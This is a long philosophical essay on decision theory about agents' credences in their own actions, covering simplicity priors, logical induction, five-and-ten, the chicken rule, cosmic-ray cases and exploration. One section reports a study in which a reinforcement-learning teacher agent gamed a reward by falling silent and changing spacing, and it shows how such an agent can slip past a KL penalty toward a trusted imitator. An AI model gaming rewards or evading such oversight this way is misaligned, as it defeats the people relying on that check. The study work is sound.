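The deviation probabilities also have a finite sum, so the lower bound that a simplicity prior gives has to shrink toward zero as the record gets longer. If the shortest program for an endless run of L's is 10 bits long, the probabilities that the reasoner gives to breaking the run add up to at most 7, however many visits it makes. Under Laplace's rule, the same sum passes 13 within a million visits and keeps growing without limit. For an agent that explores on one visit in a thousand, the sum grows by 1 every thousand visits.

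The reasoner's credence in going right doesn't shrink smoothly, because some large numbers are simple. Describing 2^20, or 1,048,576, takes only about nine bits for the 20, plus an instruction to raise 2 to that power, whereas a typical number of that size takes about 29 bits. The credence may therefore jump by a factor of up to a million on visit 1,048,576 and drop again on the next. Hutter calls these "magic numbers" and admits that they look odd. He defends them by noting that the cells of an early embryo multiply in powers of two, and that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. He adds that a reasoner seldom knows exactly how long a sequence has been running, and that averaging over the possible lengths smooths out the peaks. A million is also a magic number, so the figure of 32 bits is too high for it and the true lower bound on that visit is higher.

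### How much the constant matters

Hutter counts a constant of 100 as reasonable. If the fixed instructions took 100 bits, the bound for eight doors would fall from one in three billion to about 2 × 10^-40. Instructions of 194 bits, only about 24 typed characters of code, would bring it down to 10^-68. An awkward choice of universal computer could easily add that many bits, so the derivation doesn't firmly exclude a credence of 10^-68 in going right. But a credence of one over a googolplex would require instructions about 3 × 10^100 bits long, and no one could justify a computer that needed so many bits to count and switch.

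The constant can keep affecting very small credences as data accumulates, which weakens the usual reply that its influence fades. By Hutter's convergence theorem, the difference between the predicted probability and the true one goes to zero for every possible next symbol, but their ratio goes to 1 only for the symbols that actually occur. Two reasoners with different computers will both become almost certain of going left, but they could go on disagreeing by a factor of 2^100 about the probability of going right, since neither ever does it.

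Neth (2022) also finds that two defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. One is that the priors given by different computers converge, and the other is that the method, though uncomputable, has computable approximations, but these approximations do not always converge. Hutter advises putting all of one's scientific knowledge before the data, which makes the predictions less sensitive to any reasonable choice of computer. A reasoner that already knows about counting, doors and changes of plan would need few bits to combine them. This seems the best argument for a small constant, though it depends on what the reasoner knows and not only on the prior.

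### What counting rules out

Every prior is subject to a limit set by counting: at most 2^k mutually exclusive actions can have a credence of 2^-k or higher.

Suppose the reasoner has to type 1,000 characters on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space. It can type any of 27^1000 strings, which is about 10^1431. At most 10^68 of these can have a credence of 10^-68 or more, so nearly every string must have less. Under the simplicity prior, the exceptions are strings with short descriptions. Describing a single letter repeated a thousand times takes about 5 bits to pick the letter, plus a constant for the instruction to repeat it. Even if that instruction took 50 bits, the credence in typing only q's would be about 3 × 10^-17. A typical string takes about 4,755 bits to describe, so its credence is around 10^-1431.

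However, "type something without a pattern" is itself a simple option, and the reasoner may be nearly certain that it will do this while giving each particular patternless string a probability of 10^-1431. How small the probability of an action can be therefore depends on how finely one divides the options.

Such a tiny credence is easy to overturn. Suppose someone says they will draw a random integer between 1 and 10^100. Whatever the listener thinks of the method, they must give at least one integer a credence of 10^-100 or less. If the person draws that integer and reads it out, the listener's credence in it should rise at once to well over a half. Hearing the number supplies more than 300 bits of evidence, because the person would have been extremely unlikely to read out those digits if any other number had come up.

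The listener's credence in any one number is tiny because 10^100 similar numbers share the probability. A reasoner at the doors who gave going right a credence of 10^-100 would instead be almost certain of going left. That much confidence needs evidence, and under the simplicity prior a million left turns justify only about 29 bits of confidence, plus whatever the constant allows.

Yudkowsky has discussed a much smaller probability, 1/3↑↑↑3. He has said that he knows of no way to describe in words a hypothesis that deserves a prior that low, except for Robin Hanson's proposal about being in a unique position to affect a vast number of people. He includes even the hypotheses that purple is falling upstairs and that his socks are both white and not white. The socks hypothesis is a contradiction, so giving it a prior above zero makes sense only for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient.

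Someone told that a coin has a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of landing heads should consider that the description may be wrong, and that possibility contributes far more to their credence in heads than the stated bias does. The same applies to a reasoner with a theory of itself on which going right is that improbable. By the inequality for mixtures, a rival theory that makes going right likely keeps the act credence from falling much below 10^-40, even if the rival's weight is only 10^-40.

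### Short descriptions that no program can follow

Yudkowsky's remark relies on a link between short verbal descriptions and low complexity. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a mailing-list discussion, offers a case where this link seems to fail. Berry's paradox concerns phrases like "the smallest integer that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", which appears to define that integer in twelve. Dai's version takes an arbitrary prior P and describes an object as the first, in an alphabetical list of all possible objects, to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. That description is short, so the object should have a much higher probability than P gives it. The argument works against any P, so no prior seems able to give a high enough probability to every object with a short description.

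Abram Demski suggested in the discussion that the description might be ill-defined. Dai answered that the description is well defined for any particular P that is itself well defined.

Solomonoff's prior avoids the contradiction because the object's short description is not a program that prints it. One can approximate the prior's values only from below, by finding more programs that print a given object. An estimate below the threshold may later rise above it, and no general procedure can determine when it has stopped rising. The object therefore has high Kolmogorov complexity K despite its short description, so the lower bound of 2^-K on its probability is weak. The contradiction refutes only the informal rule that anything with a short description has a fair probability.

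The argument is stronger against a reasoner with a computable prior P. A program can calculate P for one string after another and stop at the first that falls below the threshold, so this string is hardly more complex than P itself. If the threshold is low enough, P gives the string far less probability than a simplicity prior would. One over a googolplex is certainly low enough for a prior that takes 75 megabytes to write down, like the infant's inborn wiring in Arbital's example. But the argument needs so many options that some must fall below the threshold, and with 27 characters to choose from, the strings would have to be nearly 10^100 characters long. Nobody can type a string that long, and the reasoner at the doors has only two options. The Berry-style case does limit universal priors, but counting never forces such a low probability on an agent whose options are physically available.

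*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* presents this argument alongside a similar one about truth. Suppose someone generalises Solomonoff's method so that its hypotheses are descriptions in a second-order logic, and an alien claims to own a device that decides whether any statement in that logic is true. The logic can't define its own truth predicate, so it has no finite description of the device. The generalised method therefore gives the alien's claim a probability of zero, although people would give it a small positive probability.

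Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's distribution does not assume a computable universe. It only has to match computable predictors, and a person reasoning about uncomputable things is presumably a computable predictor. Dai agreed, but then looked for bets that the distribution would lose.

The clearest of these uses the busy beaver numbers BB(n), which grow faster than anything a program can compute. A sequence consists of runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, and the runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In every round the player bets on 0 or on 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, and a bet on 1 always pays 2^-100. A person who knows how the sequence works will see that the 0s are extremely far apart after the first few runs, and will always bet on 1.

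A bettor that uses Solomonoff's distribution does worse. Whenever the current run reaches a length that it can specify in fewer than 100 bits, such as double the previous run, its credence in a 0 exceeds 2^-100 and it bets on 0. Once the runs are long, these bets always lose. These lengths are Hutter's magic numbers again, and the lower bound causes the losses because it keeps the bettor from dismissing simple possibilities that a better-informed player would dismiss. Dai also argued that a person can have a credence of 1/BB(100) in the next symbol without being able to compute that number, and can still compare it with a payoff of BB(101). If such credences are reasonable, then the lower bound reflects what programs can express and isn't a general requirement of rationality. The doors offer no comparable reason for extreme confidence, since they don't involve a function that grows faster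 than any program can compute.

### Actions that the agent's own code settles

So far the reasoner has treated its record of left turns as raw data, but an agent that knows its own source code can also try to work out what the code will do. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a method for reasoners who are uncertain about facts that calculation would settle. Each day a *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to sentences of logic. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited gains while risking only a limited sum.

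The paper proves "Occam bounds": if a theory does not refute a sentence, the inductor's probability for it settles at or above C × 2^-κ, where C is a positive constant and κ is the sentence's complexity by a measure close to K. The proof of a simpler theorem, that such a probability can't sink to zero, conveys the idea. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price went all the way to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for one dollar. Since the theory doesn't refute the sentence, all the shares might still pay out, and the trader would have beaten the market.

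The thesis needs a lower bound like this one, but this one holds only for sentences that the theory doesn't refute. Running a program shows whether the sentence "on visit 1,000,001, this program outputs *right*" is true. If the program outputs "left", the theory refutes the sentence, and *Logical Induction* proves that the probability of a refuted sentence goes to exactly zero in the limit. The Occam bounds therefore set no positive lower bound on the probability of an action that the agent's own code rules out. That probability gradually approaches the zero that the logically omniscient agent in *Embedded Agency* assigns to such an action.

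There is no guaranteed minimum on any particular day either. If someone replaced all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros and changed nothing else, the result would still satisfy the definition. The inductor also learns patterns before it can compute the answers. If the program always outputs "left" but takes longer and longer to run for later visits, the inductor's probability on day n for "right on visit n" still goes to zero, even if confirming each answer would take until long after day n. The theorem doesn't specify how fast the probability falls.

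If the theory does not determine the actions, there is again a lower bound. One can add symbols to the language that the theory has no axioms about, and let them stand for the turns at the doors. The inductor's limiting probability for any finite sequence of turns is then at least a constant multiple of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. So the same action can have a positive lower bound when the agent treats it as data, but none when the agent treats it as the output of known code. A physical agent's actions are always partly data to it, because its hardware can fail and its movements are not theorems. But if an agent fully trusts its code, any remaining credence in going right would be credence in something like the cosmic ray.

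### Imitators and first-time events

A program that imitates someone is in much the same position as the reasoner at the doors, except that it learns from another agent's record. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses a construction like Hutter's wrapper, with an event in place of the visit number. In the doors example, "as before until visit n" would become "as before until the first time the lights are out". As long as the lights have never been out, this hypothesis has made the same predictions as plain "as before", and an event can take far fewer bits to describe than a seven-digit number. If describing this event took 15 bits, the credence in going right on the first dark visit would be at least 1 in 33,000, before applying the constant. On a typical visit after a million left turns, it would be about 1 in 400 million.

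The paper's concern is with a way of keeping trained agents safe. Developers often train a program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for some measurable result, and penalise it for departing from an imitator of trusted people. They measure the departure by the *KL divergence*, which is the amount of evidence an onlooker could expect to gather that the agent was acting and not the imitator. The paper proves that when an unprecedented event E occurs, then for any score v short of the best possible there is a policy that scores above v and whose divergence in bits is less than

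d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

Here U is the measure of success, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. For each of the imitator's hypotheses, the proof constructs a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the high-scoring policy. The second hypothesis's program is longer by at most the sum above, and no past evidence distinguishes the two. The imitator therefore gives a corresponding share of its credence to the switch, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

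The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data can help only by using up the simple events, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. People, for example, still have fairly simple experiences for the first time late in life.

The "meaningful credence" that the paper derives can be very small by ordinary standards. If describing the event, the goal and the search took 1,000 bits, the imitator's credence in the switch could be as low as 10^-301. The penalty for switching is still modest for a trained agent, because the agent incurs it once and can then follow the new policy for the rest of its life. The result is most useful for the thesis about act credences when the new behaviour is very simple and needs no search.

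The paper's experiment tests a case like that. The imitator was Mixtral, an openly available language model, and the trained agent played a teacher who got a reward when a student, also played by Mixtral, gave replies that sounded positive. The agent had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Once the agent had established the silence, Mixtral predicted more of it, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

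A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The paper argues that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in a far smaller share of real conversations, so Mixtral must have assigned the silence a higher probability than its training data warranted. This is plausible, though nobody counted the conversations. Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment supports parts of the argument without directly confirming the theorem. In automated comparisons, another language model chose the untrained teacher over the one with the larger budget 89% of the time.

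As a remedy, the paper proposes an imitator that deliberately violates the lower bound. It keeps only the hypotheses with a large enough share of the posterior weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, if one remaining hypothesis gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, and the only other gives left 1 and right 0, the imitator gives left 0.9 and right 0, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the cut-off is low enough, the true description of the demonstrator is very probably among the hypotheses kept, and then the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would.

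A method can therefore learn from the same data, with its own guarantees, and still give simple actions zero probability. The lower bound comes from averaging over every hypothesis, as Bayesian reasoning requires. But the cautious imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, so they aren't credences in the usual sense. An agent trying to predict its own next action also has no demonstrator to ask.

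## Why zero and very small credences spoil the comparison of actions

A cautious imitator can give an action probability zero and ask a human for help, but an agent that must choose for itself needs to know what would follow from each of its options, including those it will reject. If its credence in an option is zero, or is tiny and mostly reflects the chance of taking that option by accident, some decision methods can't evaluate the option or evaluate it wrongly.

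Zero and very small credences cause the most trouble for *evidential decision theory*, which chooses the action whose performance would be the best news. It values an action by averaging over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given that the agent takes the action. Conditioning on an action divides by the credence in it, so if that credence is zero, the action's value is undefined. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore states the formula for this average only for propositions with a credence above zero.

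Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that can predict its own action with certainty can calculate the value of only one option, so it cannot compare its options.

Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic, which lets an agent have a credence in an outcome given an action it has ruled out. In a discussion under the post *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Demski agreed that this helps somewhat, but said it gives good answers only if the agent already knows enough about the structure of its situation. The laws of probability barely restrict credences conditional on something with probability zero. A reasoner that has ruled out going right could set the value of going right at a million or at minus a million without contradicting itself.

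### The five-and-ten problem

When an agent chooses by logical proof, a bad value for an action can lead the agent to reject it, and the rejection can then preserve the bad value. Suppose an agent has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows the rules of the situation and its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If its search is long enough, it always takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

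This is partly because, in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million dollars".

The rest comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

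1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search will then find a proof that the 5 is worth more than the 10, so the agent will take the 5.
3. It will get $5, which makes the first half of P true. It won't take the 10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

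Every step in this reasoning is correct. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that if it took the 10, it would get nothing, and this conditional is true because the agent takes the 5. Researchers call such a conditional a *spurious counterfactual*. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the argument works for any search that is long enough.

The agent above is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead it to the 5. A more even-handed agent would look for proofs about both bills, starting with the shortest, and would take the 10, since the rules make it easy to prove that taking the 10 brings $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the surroundings become harder to predict. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the trouble to a particular kind of self-knowledge. The agent has to know the order in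 which it would find proofs if they existed, for example that it would come across "the 10 brings $0" before any other statement about the 10. (UDT is *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm always produced a certain policy.)

People also have strange beliefs about options they reject. Someone who is certain that they will take the $10 might think that they would take the $5 only if they had gone blind. This does no harm, because the $10 is better anyway. A strange belief about the better option is more serious, because it keeps the agent from taking that option and finding out that the belief is wrong.

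The problem also arises for agents that don't demand proofs. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, constructs a version for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a market-like method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. The agent estimates how much it would get if it took each bill and takes the one with the higher estimate. One trader in the market starts with most of the money and uses it to keep the estimate for the 5 correct and the estimate for the 10 much too low, so the agent takes the 5. Bets about the 10 are conditional on the agent taking it, so they are void, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

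A reader suggested adding traders that would keep the agent's credence in each action above some minimum before every decision, without making the agent take the action. Another reader replied that this would not work, because the dishonest trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. So a lower bound on credences improves the agent's estimates only if the agent's behaviour matches the bound.

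### Doing what one can prove one will not do

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, offers a remedy for proof-based agents, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given formal system can prove a given statement. It chooses in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
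2. Otherwise, find for each action an amount such that the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this amount".
3. Take the action with the highest amount.

The odd first step is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that the agent won't take the 10, the agent would immediately take it, and the system would have proved something false. A *sound* system proves only truths, so if the system is sound, it contains no such proof and the agent never has to act on the first step.

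The rule also removes the spurious conditional. The system can prove from the rules of the situation that taking the 10 brings $10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 brings $0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, since the agent can't get both amounts. A sound system can't prove that about this agent, so $10 is the only amount it can prove for the 10. The agent compares $10 with $5 and takes the 10.

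The agent's action is still determined, and an onlooker who assumes that the system is sound can follow this argument and predict the action with certainty. But the system can no longer prove that the agent takes the 10, because such a proof would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the first step would then make the agent take the 5.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, only something like this rule guarantees the best result. The agent must first look, for every action, for a proof that the action brings the best conceivable outcome. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 would bring a fortune, and so it would take the 10. Absurd optimism about rejected actions protects the agent as the chicken rule does, whereas absurd pessimism keeps it from taking the better action.

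This protection doesn't extend to judging other agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using a similar proof search to find the best choice for a program that always outputs "Low", which could be just a rock with "Low" written on it. "High" would bring 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The search can prove that the rock doesn't output "Medium", so it can also prove that if the rock outputs "Medium", the result is 3. It may therefore recommend "Medium". Nothing prevents this spurious proof, because the rock can't play chicken.

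Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. And if the formal system turned out to be unsound, the rule might make the agent do something it had good reason to rule out, such as stepping off a roof.

The forum post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* considers an agent that pictures the number on a bill exactly when it is about to take that bill. Anyone who saw a scan of its brain could then tell which bill it was about to take. If the agent saw the scan and counted it as proof, the rule would make it take the other bill. If it saw the scan but didn't count it as proof, it would be nearly certain of its action and the rule wouldn't apply.

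The rule can also give conditionals a strange meaning. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that it contains a proof that the agent won't take the 10. If it did contain one, the first step would make the agent take the 10. When the agent rejects an action, the system may have to work out what that action would bring from such cases alone.

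Suppose the 10 is worth nothing if the system proves that the agent won't take it, and $10 otherwise. There is no such proof, so an agent that just took the 10 would get $10. An agent that follows the three steps takes the 5, because it reasons that it would take the 10 only if the system had proved that it wouldn't, and that the 10 would then be worthless. As in the original problem, a Löbian argument makes this pessimism support itself.

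The nearest equivalent of playing chicken for probabilities is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for agents of this kind, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Playing chicken therefore supports at most the weakest claim about act credences, that they are above zero.

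### The cosmic ray problem

A positive credence gives an action a defined value, but that value may mostly reflect a rare accident. In the cosmic ray example, an agent expects to go right only if a ray damages its circuits. The error in the value it gives to going right depends on how likely a ray is compared with going right on purpose.

Suppose going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −10. There is also a probability of 10^-9 that a ray hits the agent, forces it to go right, and costs it a further 1,000. Let d be the agent's credence that it will go right deliberately. Its total credence in going right is then 10^-9 + d, and the evidential value of going right is

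V(right) = −10 − 1,000 × 10^-9 / (10^-9 + d)

The fraction is the probability that a ray is responsible, given that the agent goes right.

| Credence in deliberately going right | Probability of a ray, given going right | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | one in a million | −10.001 |
| 10^-6 | one in a thousand | −11 |
| 10^-9 | one half | −510 |
| 10^-12 | 99.9% | −1,009 |

The agent's probabilities may be accurate in every row. If it goes right on purpose only once in a trillion visits, rays cause nearly all its right turns, so learning that it went right is strong evidence of a terrible outcome. But to choose, the agent needs to know what would happen if it decided to go right, and the value of that decision is about −10 in every row.

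The mistake is harmless here because going left is better anyway. Now suppose that going right is worth +10, with everything else unchanged. The evidential value of going right is then positive only if d is greater than 99 × 10^-9, or about one in ten million. An agent with a lower credence goes left, which makes its low credence accurate. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent, which will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes that action, it has been hit and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so evidential reasoning may favour the worse action.

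The calculation works for any numbers. Let r be the probability of the accident, H the extra harm it does, and g the amount by which deliberately going right is better than going left. The agent chooses correctly only if

d > r × (H/g − 1)

The credence needed depends on the accident rate and the stakes. If the ray's harm were a million instead of a thousand, d would have to be about 10^-4. If rays had a probability of only 10^-30, d = 10^-28 would be enough. No minimum works in every case, because even one in a thousand is too low if accidents are common or harmful enough, though 10^-68 suffices if they are rare enough.

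A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee a high enough credence either. After a million left turns, it gave a planned change of behaviour a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-9, before the constant is applied. This is about forty times too small for an agent that stands to gain 10, which would value going right at about −276. The agent's credence in a planned change also tends to fall as the record gets longer, while the rate of cosmic rays stays the same.

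The estimate depends on how the agent's credence in going right divides between going right for ordinary reasons and going right because something has broken. A lower bound on that total credence would not solve the problem, because the ray already keeps it at 10^-9 or more. More frequent rays would raise the total and make the estimate worse.

The agent could try to separate these cases by treating its option as *deciding* to go right. This works if the ray only affects its movements, as a seizure might push someone's hand onto a button. It fails if the ray damages the circuits that make decisions, because deciding to go right would then be evidence of damage. Uncertainty about its hardware doesn't solve the proof-based agent's problem either. Even if the agent is only 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious argument can often still go through conditional on its facing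 that problem.

### Exploration as a way to enforce a bound

An agent can keep its credence in a deliberate right turn high by exploring. In the original cosmic ray case, an agent that explores on one visit in a thousand would value going right at about −10.001. In Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, the trader who misprices the 10 loses money whenever the agent explores, and the agent ends up taking the 5 about as often as it explores.

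One way to build such an agent is to make it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is the chicken rule again, with a probability threshold in place of a proof. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it knew it was not exploring, its credence in going right could fall to zero again, and it might conclude that what it learned on exploratory visits did not apply to ordinary ones.

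If going right lowers the agent's utility by 10, exploring at a rate of 10^-3 loses an average of 0.01 per visit. A rate of 10^-7 makes this loss ten thousand times smaller, but the agent waits an average of ten million visits between trials. Some options are too dangerous to try even once. If the right-hand door opens onto a deadly drop, an agent that explores on one visit in a thousand has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 visits.

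The agent could instead explore less and less often. If it explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit, it will explore about 14 times in the first million visits and never stop, even though the proportion of exploratory visits shrinks toward zero. Its act credence then has no fixed minimum, yet it keeps gathering evidence. A simplicity prior's credences in leaving a simple routine fall too quickly for this because their sum is finite. An agent that left its routine at random with those probabilities would almost certainly eventually stop leaving it.

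Even exploration that has no downside can mislead an agent, because the consequences of an action can depend on why the agent took it. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this objection in a comment on Demski's post. If an agent betrays a partner only because it was exploring, the partner may forgive it and go on cooperating. The agent will then conclude that betrayal is usually followed by cooperation, which would be false if it betrayed partners by choice. Similarly, an interviewer who can read a job applicant's source code might overlook a tiny chance of random theft, but would not hire an applicant that steals as a matter of policy.

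Garrabrant gives a version in which exploration reliably leads to the worse result. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward, say $1,000, if a predictor expects it to take the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets $1,005, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets $10. The predictor knows no more than the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. When the agent does explore, the prediction is therefore the same whichever bill it takes, and the 10 always brings $5 more. The agent learns from this to take the 10 almost every time and misses the $1,000.

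In other problems, exploration itself can cause harm. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, which can include exploration. If the agent crosses only to explore, every crossing ends in an explosion, so it never learns that it could have crossed safely by choice. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later summary of his views, Demski calls the problem "real and concerning" and concedes that evidential agents behave foolishly in it.

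In a blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the evidential calculation would go wrong even if the agent's credence in the better action were as high as one half. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains all this.

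Given that the letter has arrived, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million if it pays, whereas there is a scandal and it loses $150 million if it refuses. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. On average, an agent with a policy of paying loses $100.2 million, because it receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, while one with a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

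Demski considers an agent that explores, so that paying and refusing both have positive credences and therefore defined values. But if the researcher's predictions also cover exploration, a random refusal is still perfectly correlated with a scandal, and the values are the same as before. The agent's mistake therefore doesn't depend on how small its credence in refusing is.

In the discussion of the same post, Demski still sees exploration as a clue to how agents should reason about untaken actions. He compares it to proof-based reasoning, which works as though the exploration rate had fallen to zero. The unusual action never happens in reality, but it still happens in some of the strange cases that the formal system can't exclude. He adds that this works only when the agent already knows the structure of its situation logically, because an agent that has to learn the structure must actually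 explore.

### The causal theorist's reply

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. In a common version, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent represents its situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate going right, it deletes every arrow into its action, sets the action to "right", and works out the effects along the remaining arrows.

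In the cosmic ray problem, one of the deleted arrows leads from the ray to the right turn, so a hypothetical right turn is no evidence of a ray, and going right is worth almost exactly −10. The calculation never divides by the act credence, so the answer is the same whether that credence is 10^-3, 10^-12 or zero. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* sets out a causal theory that doesn't depend on graphs. For each action and each way the world might be, a function gives the probabilities of what the action would bring about, and this function is separate from the agent's credence in the action.

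A causal theorist can therefore say that the difficulty comes from using the wrong kind of conditional, and that a lower bound on act credences is unnecessary. This seems right for the cosmic ray problem, provided the agent has the correct causal graph. The blackmail letter also supports the causal theorist, since a causal agent refuses to pay because it sees that paying can't prevent a scandal.

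It is harder to say where the graph comes from. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no single item labelled "the agent's action". Drawing a boundary around the action may also leave out real effects, for example if some choices need so much computation that the machine overheats. Demski complains that counterfactual reasoning has so many adjustable parts that it can support almost any answer someone already finds intuitive.

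A causal agent can also be wrong about a door it never opens. If its causal graph wrongly implies that going right loses 1,009, it will go left every time and never discover the error. Causal decision theory removes the division by a small credence, but the agent still needs evidence about the actions it rejects.

### Demski's Dutch-book argument

Demski has argued that a causal agent can't simply ignore the evidential value of an action. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski (2019) constructs a *Dutch book* against causal agents, which is a set of bets that they accept one at a time and that together lose them money whatever happens. The construction uses the Death in Damascus case, where a man has to choose between two towns and Death has predicted his choice.

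Suppose the man chooses each town with probability one half and, reasoning causally, thinks he has an even chance of escaping whichever he chooses. While he is choosing, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. By his causal calculation the bet is worth 0.5 more than it costs, so he accepts. Once he has chosen, he returns to his ordinary credences and concludes that Death will be waiting for him. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 to give up the possible payment of 3, and he accepts. He has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

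Demski later revised the argument to cover any action whose causal value differs from its evidential value. Suppose the causal value of going right is higher by an amount G. The bookmaker makes two offers:

1. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells a bet that applies only if the agent goes right. It pays the causal value of going right minus whatever the agent actually gets. By its ordinary credences, the agent expects the bet to pay G if it goes right, so the bet is worth P(right) × G, and the agent will buy it for slightly less.
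2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back at half price. If the agent goes left, the bet pays nothing. If it goes right, the causal calculation gives the bet an average payment of zero. The agent therefore prefers to sell, whichever way it goes.

The agent has lost half the price and gained nothing. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't, such as which door the agent will choose.

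The argument applies only to actions with a positive credence. If P(right) is zero, the first bet is worth nothing to the agent, so the agent won't buy it. If the credence is positive but tiny, the loss is tiny too. With a G of 1,000 and an act credence of 10^-68, the bookmaker could make no more than 10^-65. Demski accepts that a larger difference between the two values is tolerable when the action is less probable. The argument therefore gives no reason to think act credences are above any particular value. It only limits how causal agents can value actions to which they give substantial credence.

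Demski notes in the comments that the loss shrinks in proportion to the act credence only if G stays the same. In the cosmic ray problem, G grows as the agent's credence in deliberately going right falls. With a deliberate credence of 10^-3, G is about 0.001. With a deliberate credence of 10^-12, G is about 999 and the total credence in going right is about 10^-9. The bet is worth about 10^-6 in both cases, which is the probability of a ray multiplied by the harm it does.

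It is doubtful whether the Dutch book works against a careful causal agent in this case. In response to the first version, a commenter called Diffractor objected that bets large enough to tempt the agent to go right would change the problem, because going right would then be its best option and no longer a sign of a ray. Demski answered by making the bets too small to affect the decision. But a causal agent may also allow for a ray that strikes after it has decided to go left. The bet would still have a 10^-9 chance of paying about 1,000, so the agent would refuse to sell it at half price.

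A similar difficulty arises if the agent's credence in going right comes from forced exploration. The agent may sell the bet whenever it acts on its preferred choice, but the bet is valuable when exploration overrides that choice. If the agent doesn't sell then, the bookmaker has no sure profit. Demski answers that a decision theory should give good advice to all kinds of agents, including those that explore, and that causal decision theory would advise an exploring agent to sell every time.

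*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related case with two scenarios. In the first, an agent loses money on average in a single choice because it follows causal decision theory. The second extends this to a Dutch book over time. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, and he considers Troll Bridge the main obstacle to this view.

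Demski has also suggested that a difference between the two values can give an agent a reason to try the action. An agent that can't tell whether it would lose 10 or 1,009 by deliberately going right could find out by doing it. If it will face the same doors many more times and doesn't fear a trap, the information may well be worth the loss, and its credence in going right should then not be tiny. If it does fear a trap, it has no such reason to experiment, and the two values may differ forever.

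## What ideal self-predicting agents believe about their own actions

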